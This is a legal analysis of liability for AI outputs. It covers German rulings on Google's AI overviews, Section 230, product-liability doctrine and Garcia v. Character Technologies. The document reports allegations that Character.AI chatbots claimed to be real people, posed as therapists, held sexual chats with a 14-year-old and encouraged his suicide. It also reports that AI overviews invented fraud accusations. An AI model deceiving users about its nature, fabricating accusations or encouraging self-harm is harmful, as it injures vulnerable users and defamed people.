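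A rule that depends on notice leaves the first victims without a remedy. If the electrician loses a job because of the chatbot's answer before she knows about it, her letter comes too late for that loss. As a private person she can still argue negligence, but she would need evidence of what precautions were reasonable, which Walters lacked.

### Google's AI overviews in German courts

Under German law, a victim who only wants to stop a statement does not have to prove fault. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted an injunction to a publishing house and a related company (LG München I 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". The AI overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also listed the features of the alleged scam and recommended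 what customers should do. The system had confused the two companies with unrelated firms. One page it cited was a law firm's warning about another company and did not mention either of them.

The publishers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text.

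Google argued that it was only helping people find other people's information. German courts usually require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. But the Munich court held that the AI overview was Google's own content because the system had evaluated the results in its own words, arranged them in its own structure and, above all, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It could also compare a summary with its sources, which is far easier than investigating every website. Because the overview was its own content, Google could not use the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies hosting other people's content.

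Google also argued that users know to check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that German law already protects people against false headlines even if the article is accurate. It added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources. This reasoning deals with warnings better than *Walters* did because it considers how ordinary people use the service, although these overviews carried no warning that they might be unreliable.

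The court accepted that Google could invoke the right to express opinions but gave that right little weight, because an AI-generated opinion was "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction, in the translation quoted by Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Google therefore had a speaker's responsibility but only part of a speaker's protection. These positions can be consistent, since a company can be responsible for words that don't express its beliefs, such as the wording on its medicine bottles.

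Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considered the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The ruling's practical effect is limited. The order forbids repetition, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awards no damages. The court also suggested that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide the point because Google had received one. Google said it would appeal, according to Foo (2026) in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*. No decision on an appeal had emerged by early December 2026.

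Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI overviews. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that a search engine's AI named cheap imitations when users asked for alternatives to the company's brands. The court rejected the claim because the operator neither controlled the content of the text nor presented it as its own advertising. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this approach and warns that the Munich approach could lead companies to block too much.

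The results are compatible. The trademark question is whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication, which is narrower than the question of who made a statement. The perfume summaries also drew on websites that compared the products, whereas no website had linked the publishers to the other firms. But the courts disagree about the operator's control. The Munich court held the operator responsible because it alone can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court held that it merely provides the technical means.

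### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court treated an online bulletin board as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts. The main provision is one sentence, and each part limits who can use the protection.

Section 230 says that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service", which covers websites, search engines and probably chatbots, shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". It doesn't block claims that do not depend on publishing, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about an app's own design. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A statement can therefore have several providers, and a company that is one of them loses the protection.

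Where Section 230 applies, it protects a company even after someone has notified it of the harmful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted Kenneth Zeran's phone number in advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. The Fourth Circuit held that AOL was immune even if it had known about the posts. Starbuck's letters are the strongest part of his case, but they would not help him if Section 230 covered the outputs.

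The leading test of who developed content comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Roommates.com required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say what they wanted in a roommate. The court denied the site immunity for those questions because they produced the alleged discrimination, but allowed it immunity for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked. The site still won the case in 2012, when the court held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

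Search snippets, the few lines of a page shown under a link, are the easiest case. Colin O'Kroley found that Google's snippet for his name put the words "indecency with a child" just before the title of his unrelated lawsuit, because the two cases were next to each other in a published list. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because someone else had written all the words and shortening them was ordinary editing.

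A generated summary is harder to classify. Suppose a former customer writes online that the electrician's work caused a fire, and the chatbot accurately summarises the post. The chatbot's wording is new, but the accusation came from the customer. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the company can argue that it contributed nothing unlawful. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted a similar argument when search engines had turned false addresses from scam locksmiths into pins on a map. The argument fails if the summary creates the falsehood, for example by leaving out the post's statement that investigators had cleared the electrician.

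When a model invents an accusation, the company has almost no argument that the words are someone else's. It could say that the model learned its language from other people's writing, but none of those people said that the electrician lost her licence. Section 230 normally leaves the victim free to sue the original author, but here there is nobody else to sue. The Munich court also relied on the lack of another defendant when it refused to treat Google as an intermediary. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Eugene Volokh, concludes that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch likewise suggested that a poem or polemic written by AI goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's material.

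The home-repair company might have a better argument than the developer. It licensed the model, so it could say the developer is the "other" provider of the answer. The words "in part" are the obstacle, because the company also wrote the standing instructions and trained an adapter on its own manuals. A firm that only passed on the developer's output would have a stronger claim to immunity, but the developer would then have no such claim.

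No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for text its own model generated. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds. Google has often relied on Section 230 in disputes over search results but did not raise it in its motion against Starbuck.

### Anderson v. TikTok and the cost of claiming a feed as speech

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on a ruling about speech to deny TikTok immunity for its recommendation feed. TikTok had recommended a "blackout challenge" video to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, who died after copying it. A trial judge had dismissed her mother's suit on the ground that Section 230 protected TikTok, because another user had made the video.

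Judge Patty Shwartz, writing for the appeals court, revived much of the suit. A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that compiling other people's posts can be a platform's own expression. Shwartz reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's speech, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech. She noted that the result might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.

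The reasoning conflates two questions, though it has the appeal of stopping a company from calling a feed its own expression when a state regulates it and someone else's when a parent sues. *Moody* concerned expressive choices about what to include, while Section 230 depends on who provided the information. The editor of a book of letters makes an expressive choice about which to include, but other people wrote the letters. Publishers also select and arrange material, so if doing so turned a website into the speaker, Section 230 would protect very little. In 2025, the Fourth Circuit held that Facebook was immune for the way its algorithm arranged posts.

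Shwartz thought TikTok's feed fell outside the question *Moody* had left open, because its algorithm used age and other information as well as users' behaviour. Judge Davila's ruling on California's feed law supports the opposite conclusion. If he is right, the companies have a weaker free-speech defence, but the argument the court used to deny TikTok immunity in *Anderson* also rests on a false premise. Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately in *Anderson*, would have allowed part of the suit without relying on *Moody*. He read Section 230 as protecting a platform that hosts a video but not one that knowingly recommends it.

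A chatbot developer has less to lose than TikTok by calling its output speech. TikTok gave up Section 230, a defence that had worked in many courts, but that defence probably never covered a developer whose model invents an accusation. The developer's greater risk is in the defamation claim itself, where a plaintiff could quote the company's free-speech brief as evidence that it regards the chatbot's sentences as its own.

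## Product, service or information: the tort law of software

Defamation law protects reputations, so someone injured physically or psychologically by software usually sues for negligence, a defective product, or both. The product claim fails if a court decides the software is a service or information.

### What counts as a product

Most courts start from section 19 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, which the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Product Liability for Risk Assessment Tool* (2019) reprints. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", such as a car or a power drill. Other things, such as electricity, are products if they are distributed and used enough like tangible goods for the same rules to make sense. Services are not products, even when a business sells them. A separate clause excludes human blood and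 tissue from the rules.

Lawyers who defend manufacturers read this narrowly. Bexis (2023), writing on the Drug & Device Law blog, argued that both Restatements limit products to physical things. The examples in section 19 do not fit that reading well. The section excludes blood, which is physical and which hospitals charge for, but includes electricity, which is intangible. A court therefore also has to consider whether the reasons for strict liability apply.

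Many of those reasons come from Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand. Traynor agreed with his colleagues that she should win, but he thought she should not have to prove negligence at all. In 1963 he persuaded the court to adopt that rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, after a home power tool threw a piece of wood at its user's head. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on California law, traces four reasons to his opinions:

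- Manufacturers can anticipate dangers and guard against them, while the public cannot.
- Buyers rely on mass-produced goods that they have no means of inspecting.
- A manufacturer can insure against injuries and treat the premium as a cost of doing business, whereas one injury can ruin the victim.
- Finding the careless act somewhere in a long production process is difficult and expensive.

These reasons apply less to services. An electrician works for one customer at a time, under a contract. If she does the job badly, the customer can usually find out what she did wrong, so negligence is easier to prove.

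Information is excluded because a publisher that had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful it had been, might stop publishing anything about medicine or wiring. The commentary on section 19 approves of courts that have refused, on free speech grounds, to impose strict liability for false information.

The home-repair chatbot has features of a product, a service and information. Its weights are the same for every subscriber, and no subscriber can inspect them, so it resembles the bottles and power tools in Traynor's opinions. It also resembles a service because it answers each customer individually, as an electrician would, and information because it delivers only words.

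### Goods and services in contract law

Contract law has its own test for separating goods from services. The Uniform Commercial Code defines goods as things that are movable when the parties identify them as the subject of the sale. If a contract mixes goods and services, its main purpose determines which rules most courts apply to the whole contract. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit held that software was a good even though the seller had also promised support. The court compared a program to a professor's lecture, which is not a good when she delivers it but becomes one when it is printed as a book.

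The law treats mistakes in a book differently. In *Cardozo v. True* (1977), a woman in Florida fell ill after tasting a raw plant while preparing it from a cookbook recipe. The court accepted that the cookbook was a good, but held that the bookshop's implied promise of quality covered only the physical book, not the advice in it.

A program can therefore be a good in contract law without being a product in tort law. The contract label determines which rules govern a bargain, such as whether the law implies a promise of quality and how long the buyer has to sue. Sellers can often disclaim that promise, but they usually cannot disclaim strict liability for injuring a consumer. The label would do little to help the home-repair subscriber. A court might well call his subscription a service because he never receives a copy of the software, and the terms he accepted probably disclaim any promise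 of quality.

British consumer law avoids part of this problem. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 treats "digital content" as a separate category and requires traders who charge for it to supply content of satisfactory quality. But the right normally belongs only to the customer, so a houseguest who followed the same advice could not rely on that right.

### A mushroom guide and four flight charts

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate mushrooms, relying on the descriptions in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The American publisher had neither written nor edited the book, which it bought from a British firm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher.

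Judge Joseph Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. Under this distinction, product liability could cover a reader poisoned by toxic ink but not one poisoned by bad advice. Sneed feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it sells. Classifying something as information rather than a service can therefore leave an injured person worse off, since a service provider such as an electrician owes her customer a duty of care.

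The mushroom pickers relied on a series of cases about Jeppesen, a company that sells charts for pilots landing by instruments. In each case a plane had crashed, and the court treated the chart as a product.

| Case | What was wrong with the chart |
|---|---|
| *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) | The figures were correct, but two drawings of the approach to Las Vegas appeared to share a scale when one covered five times the distance of the other |
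| *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983) | It showed a full instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport that did not have one |
| *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) | It faithfully reproduced a faulty government procedure for landing at an airport in Alaska |
| *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985) | It left out the highest hill near an airport in New York State |

Sneed distinguished these charts as highly technical tools, like a compass, and thought the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use one. He added that "computer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product. Plaintiffs have quoted that remark ever since, although the decision did not depend on it.

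The distinction between a thing and its content cannot explain these results. Only in *Aetna* was the chart's design at fault rather than its information. The missing hill was an error of fact, like a wrong description of a mushroom, and in *Brocklesby* Jeppesen did not even make the error. Like the charts, the mushroom guide was a practical tool, since readers compared its descriptions with what they had picked to decide what to eat.

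A better explanation is that strict liability for charts does little harm to free speech. Charts state facts, such as where a hill is, pilots must act on them within seconds, and nobody uses one to argue a point of view. The court reasoned similarly about Recurrence, the currency-trading program whose customers were supposed to obey its signals without thinking. But whether a mushroom is edible is also a matter of fact, so this explanation would also support strict liability for parts of the guide. The American Law Institute was not fully convinced by the Jeppesen cases either. Its commentary suggests that courts should treat a false chart as a misrepresentation, not a defective product.

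In *Saloomey*, the Second Circuit had offered a different test, contrasting mass-produced charts with plans an architect draws up for one client. A chatbot fits both descriptions, because a mass-produced system writes a new answer for each user. SCOCAblog's essay would resolve this by treating the system as the product and the personalised result as a use of it, as a hammer remains a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. That works if the fault is in the system, but it is less convincing if the plaintiff's only evidence of a fault is one bad answer.

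*Hardin v. PDX* (2014) is the closest case to the missing instruction about the circuit breaker. A California patient had a severe reaction to a prescription drug. Her pharmacy's leaflet had omitted the most serious warning because the pharmacy's software could print a shortened version. The software company argued that it was only passing on information. The state appeals court let her claim continue on the theory that the program itself was defective, not the information it produced. The home-repair subscriber could similarly argue that a faulty system removed a warning he needed. This would be harder to argue because a language model may never have produced a warning, whereas PDX's software cut one from an existing text.

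### The bail formula in Rodgers v. Christie

The most quoted ruling against treating an algorithm as a product involved one much simpler than a language model. In 2017 New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with a system based on risk. Before deciding whether to release a defendant, judges there consult the Public Safety Assessment, a formula developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. It turns nine facts, mostly from court records, into scores for the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. On the new-crime scale, another pending charge adds three points and a past jail or prison sentence adds two, but illegal possession of a gun adds none.

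On April 5, 2017, state police arrested Jules Black and charged him with possessing a gun as a convicted felon. A court released him the next day without requiring money bail, which the later complaint attributed to his low score. Three days after his release, he allegedly murdered 26-year-old Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation under New Jersey's Products Liability Act, arguing that the formula was defective because it ignored gun possession and sex crimes.

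Judge Joseph Rodriguez dismissed the suit in June 2019. He found that the formula was neither tangible nor similar to the intangible items in section 19, and that the foundation did not distribute it commercially. He described it as a rubric that gives judges information and recommendations, which are "properly treated as speech, rather than product". He also held that June Rodgers had not adequately alleged causation, since a judge must consider other evidence and may reject the recommendation. The foundation's response, Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), emphasised the causation finding.

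The Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal in March 2020. Krause (2020), in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, gave two reasons. First, the foundation did not distribute the formula commercially, a finding that Rodgers had not challenged on appeal. Second, the formula was not "remotely" analogous to tangible property, because the complaint itself called it an "algorithm" or "formula". Krause, who later wrote the printable-gun decision, agreed with Rodriguez that information and ideas are not products, based partly on the definition of a product and partly on the "serious First Amendment concerns" that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise.

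The short ruling therefore refers to mathematics, speech and product, but gives them different weight. The court classed the assessment as an idea because it is a formula, and ideas are not products. The First Amendment supported that conclusion but did not decide the case. Krause was more careful than Rodriguez, who had written that speech of this kind is "not subject to tort liability." The commentary he cited covers only strict liability, and a claim that the foundation had been careless would have raised a different issue.

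The ruling is weaker authority than its frequent citation suggests. It does not bind later courts, and Krause noted that Rodgers argued that the formula caused harm but did not address the definition of a product. A clerk could calculate these scores on paper, although the American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020) describes the dispute as one about software. By contrast, a company that charges for a chatbot distributes it commercially, and usually no judge reviews the chatbot's answer before it can cause injury.

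The outcome might also have been different if a manufacturer had built the same formula into a physical device, such as an electronic lock that opened a cell whenever the score was low enough. The lock would clearly have been a product, and the formula's omission of gun charges would have been part of the lock's design.

### From whole apps to single features

Plaintiffs began to have more success when they blamed a specific part of an app for their harm, rather than the whole app. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). In May 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road and hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on top of a photo or video. The parents of two of the men argued that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour,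 and that Snap knew this.

The Ninth Circuit rejected Snap's Section 230 defence because the parents were suing over Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product, not over anything it had published. Snap could have removed the filter without changing any of its users' messages. Because the claim was for negligent design, the court did not need to decide whether Snapchat qualified for strict liability.

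In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied this approach to a much larger dispute. Hundreds of young people had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that the companies had designed their platforms to be addictive. Her order in the Northern District of California's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation* declined to classify the platforms as a whole. She considered each feature separately, in three steps:

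1. Would fixing the feature require the company to change how it publishes other people's posts? If so, Section 230 blocks a claim that the design is defective.
2. Would fixing it require the company to change its own speech? If so, the First Amendment may block the claim.
3. Is the feature more like personal property, or more like ideas, content and free expression? DLA Piper (2024) describes this comparison as her test for a product.

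The table pairs some of the claims she allowed with related ones that Section 230 barred.

| Subject | Allowed | Barred |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | No tools for users to limit their own time | No default limits on the length of sessions |
| Children's safety | Weak age checks and parental controls | Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers |
| Stopping | Obstacles to deleting an account | A feed with no end |
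| Images and posts | Filters that change a person's appearance | Limiting posts to short or disappearing content |

She also found that Section 230 barred design claims about algorithms that promote addictive use. The First Amendment barred a claim about how often the companies sent their own notifications, because limiting them would change when and how much the companies spoke. But the features behind the barred claims could still support a claim for failure to warn, since a company can warn users about an endless feed without changing what is in it.

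Parental controls counted as products because they do the same job as a child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle. This kind of comparison works well for such features. The distinctions between time limits are much finer, because optional and default limits both reduce how many posts a child sees. With an optional limit, the user decides to stop, whereas with a default limit, the company stops publishing.

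*Bogard v. TikTok* (2025) tested the method on tools for reporting harmful videos. The companies argued that such tools could not be products, but according to the law firm Dechert, the court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs were actually objecting that the companies had left certain videos up after receiving reports. Another firm, Benesch, quotes the court as saying that this was "not an objection to the functionality of the reporting tool itself". A poor decision about a report is therefore not a product defect, though a report button that did nothing might be.

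Not every court accepts the method. A month before Gonzalez Rogers's order, a California state court (2023) held that social media platforms are not products, although it allowed a negligence claim. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was handling the state's own group of addiction cases, reasoned that a platform is intangible and that each person uses it differently. She thought negligence was better suited to new technology. In *Neville v. Snap* (2024), another Los Angeles judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let product claims proceed over fentanyl that dealers had sold through Snapchat. Courts applying California law have also split over whether Uber's app is a product, according to SCOCAblog.

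### The K.G.M. verdict

Kuhl's cases produced the first verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified by the court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, after five weeks of evidence, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her.

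The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's share of the total was 70 percent, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was 30 percent, or $1.8 million.

Kaley's lawyers had to prove that the companies were careless, because Kuhl had removed the product liability claims in 2023, though many people still describe the result as a product liability verdict. They succeeded partly because they had access to internal evidence and questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in front of the jury. The same kind of evidence supported the punitive award. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from Kaley's side, quotes Kuhl's finding that Meta had shown "willful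 and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Kaley won without the product liability claims, but a plaintiff with one modest injury and no large group of similar cases could rarely afford a trial like this.

On June 9 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies filed appeals in July. Other courts have since dealt with parts of the same dispute:

- The highest court in Massachusetts had already ruled in April that Section 230 does not block the state's suit over Instagram's design, because the alleged harm comes from the design and not from what users post (Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026)).
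- In August the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued. Meta and TikTok therefore could not appeal before the end of the federal cases, and the court did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers had sorted the features correctly.

Settlements have kept other cases from testing the law. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every state and to change how its apps work for teenagers. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Meta left a second Los Angeles trial two days after jury selection began in October, and Snap settled on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial*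 (2026). These payments show how seriously the companies take the risk, but they do not establish a legal rule, as an appeal in Kaley's case still could.

### Whether design can be separated from content

The companies argue that it cannot. They have relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment since Meta's *Defendants' Supplemental Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2023). On their view, autoplay and endless scrolling are ways of showing people posts, and nobody would become addicted to an endless feed of blank squares, so a jury that blames the feed is blaming the posts in it. The companies also say that choosing what to show next is the kind of editorial judgement the Supreme Court described in *Moody v. NetChoice*. After Kuhl's ruling in June, Meta's spokesperson said that the plaintiffs' theory "attempts to improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment".

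Kuhl based her answer partly on the evidence. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that Meta's features caused Kaley's harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Godoy reports for Reuters that the court repeatedly instructed the jury not to consider content. This shows that no particular post was to blame, but it does not fully answer the companies' objection, because a feature that works with almost any content can still need some content.

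*Lemmon* provides a better reply to the companies' objection, which is that content can be part of the chain of events without being the reason for liability. If a theatre locks its fire exits, the audience is in danger only because people came to see the play, but the owner can unlock the doors without changing the script. Companies can likewise change age checks, parental controls and account deletion without changing the content, so their objection fails for all three.

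The objection is much stronger for a ranking algorithm, since the only way to repair it is to show users different posts or change their order. An endless feed is an intermediate case. Requiring the feed to end does not favour any post over another, but it does make the company stop showing posts at some point. Gonzalez Rogers treated the endless feed as publishing, while Kuhl allowed plaintiffs to blame endless scrolling as a feature. Both judges separated design from content but classified the same feature differently, which suggests that an appeals court will need a more exact test.

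The separation is harder still for a chatbot. A filter that adds "switch off the circuit" to every answer about wiring exists only to change the words, so the subscriber could not say that his proposed fix leaves content alone. He may not need to, because the *Lemmon* test protects other people's content, and the chatbot's answer is probably the company's own. He would still have to persuade a court that the missing filter is more like a hill missing from a flight chart than a mistake in a mushroom guide.

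## Garcia v. Character Technologies: one chatbot under every label

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the death of a child. In May 2025, the federal judge in Florida hearing the case had to decide whether a chatbot app could be a product, whether its output was speech, and whether Google could be liable for helping to build the app.

### The facts alleged

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to "Characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, started using it in April 2023. He mostly talked to Characters from the series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left his school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about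 the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

His parents took away his phone on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and told one of the Characters that he would come home to her. The chatbot, still playing its role, encouraged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October for herself and his estate. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out these facts in her *Order* (2025), filed on May 21. She took them as true when deciding the motion to dismiss, and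 no trial tested them.

### Defects in the app and expressions within it

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Garcia replied that it had features of both a service and a product. Judge Conway relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The Florida trial judge in that case held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea or expression in it.

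Conway adopted almost the same wording. She wrote that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character ...". Claims that arise from ideas or expressions within the app fall outside product liability. She had little Florida authority to rely on. Besides *Brookes*, she cited a magistrate judge's recommendation in a case about the dating app Grindr, but the court never adopted that recommendation because the parties ended the case first.

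Unlike Judge Gonzalez Rogers in the social media cases, she did not test each feature separately. She gave examples of both kinds of allegation, but some fit her categories better than others.

| Allegation | Conway's category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | Well, because an age check works the same way whatever the chatbot writes |
| Users had no way to report problems | Design | Well, for the same reason |
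| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Less well, because the missing filter would act on words |
| Characters had human mannerisms, such as stuttering and "Uhm" | Design | Poorly, because these mannerisms are words |
| Conversations were sexual | Content | Well, although the missing filter describes much the same problem |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | Well |

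Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A plaintiff can therefore recover for harm that words caused if the design was at fault. This helps in a case like the last exchange, where the request to come home was dangerous because of who was reading it, not because the line itself was defective. But almost any message is possible only because of some design choice, so a court that took this reasoning literally could treat every complaint about content as one about design.

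Garcia would have needed more evidence at trial even on the age check. Until August 2024 the app was rated 12 and over, so a check that enforced the rating would have let Sewell in. She would have had to show that a reasonable company would have set a higher limit or given teenagers a different version. The company made a similar change in October 2025, when it announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 and introduced age verification, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Under federal evidence rules, Garcia generally could not have used this later change to prove a defect, but she could have used it to show that the change was feasible if the company had denied that.

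In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), law professor Eric Goldman called the line between app and expression "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that design choices are themselves expression, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. The age-check argument became weaker five weeks after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages, although that decision does not settle the question for a general chatbot. Goldman's first argument holds for the chatbot's mannerisms but not for a reporting button, which a court can assess without reading any conversations.

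### The speech ruling and its headlines

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the entire suit, because the app's users had a right to receive its output. Conway first asked whether a company may rely on its customers' rights. Litigants usually have to assert their own rights, but courts make an exception for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Conway held that Character Technologies could likewise assert its users' rights.

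The company then had to show that its users were receiving speech. It compared its chatbots to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people talking on social media, both of which courts had protected. Conway replied that the company had to explain the similarity. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, but the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She thought the output was more like Justice Barrett's example in *Moody* of an AI tool left to determine which posts are hateful, where it is hard to find a human choice. She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

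Character Technologies had made Conway's question harder to answer by never saying who was speaking. Goldman suggested that the company chose this so it could still deny being the publisher if someone sued it for defamation. He also thought Conway was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech.

News coverage often overstated the ruling. The law firm Akin Gump titled its note *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), and the news site Cheddar ran the headline *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The defendants had relied on the rights of human users, and Conway dealt with the chatbot's own rights in a footnote. Verfassungsblog (2025), a German site on constitutional law, correctly reported that she had left open whether the output was speech. The company could have raised its First Amendment argument again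 once there was evidence about how the model produced its replies.

Her ruling on users' rights was narrow too. She let the company assert users' "purported" right to receive the output, but whether they had that right still depended on whether the output was speech. The defendants still lost the chance to end the suit before the expensive exchange of evidence.

In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, found an inconsistency in the order. Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as expressive, but a few pages later excluded "ideas or expressions within the app", which included the chatbot's replies, from the product claims. Bambauer also rejected the argument that output is less expressive because it gives users what they want. A film is still speech even if the studio chose every costume and line of dialogue to please paying audiences.

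Conway could answer that "expression" has two meanings here. Product liability excludes words and ideas partly because of how it defines a product, whereas she framed the First Amendment question as whether a person had chosen to express something. That makes the order consistent, but Bambauer's criticism still has force because free speech is also a reason for the exclusion, as it was in *Rodgers*. The exclusion also gave the company some of the protection it had sought under the First Amendment. Bambauer herself thought the product ruling was correct because limiting the claims to design avoided the usual free-speech defences.

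### Claims that needed neither label

Garcia's negligence claim did not depend on whether the app was a product. Garcia first argued that the defendants had a duty to prevent Sewell's suicide because they controlled the chatbot. Florida imposes that duty only on those with custody of the person, such as hospitals, and Conway found no authority for extending it. She accepted a broader argument, based on the Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take reasonable precautions. The complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, whereas the court in the Ozzy Osbourne case had found that the musician could not have foreseen a listener's death.

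The deceptive-practices claim covered some of the chatbot's own words. Garcia alleged that many Characters, when asked, insisted they were real people, and that Sewell believed them. Conway let her pursue this under Florida's consumer protection statute. Garcia also complained about Characters that posed as licensed therapists, but she had not alleged that Sewell believed they were licensed. Goldman objected that a Character's claim to be human is part of the fiction, not marketing. That is a fair description when the users are adults who know the Character is fictional, but the complaint alleged that Sewell, who was 14, did not know this.

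Three further claims survived on limited grounds:

- **Failure to warn.** Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risks. The defendants objected that she had not shown any habit of reading warnings, and Conway found no rule that she had to.
- **Negligence per se**, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness. The statute in question bans simulating sexual activity live online for a child under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation can do that, so Conway left the question for later.
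- **Unjust enrichment.** Conway was not ready to say that access to the app was adequate payment for Sewell's subscription fees and personal data.

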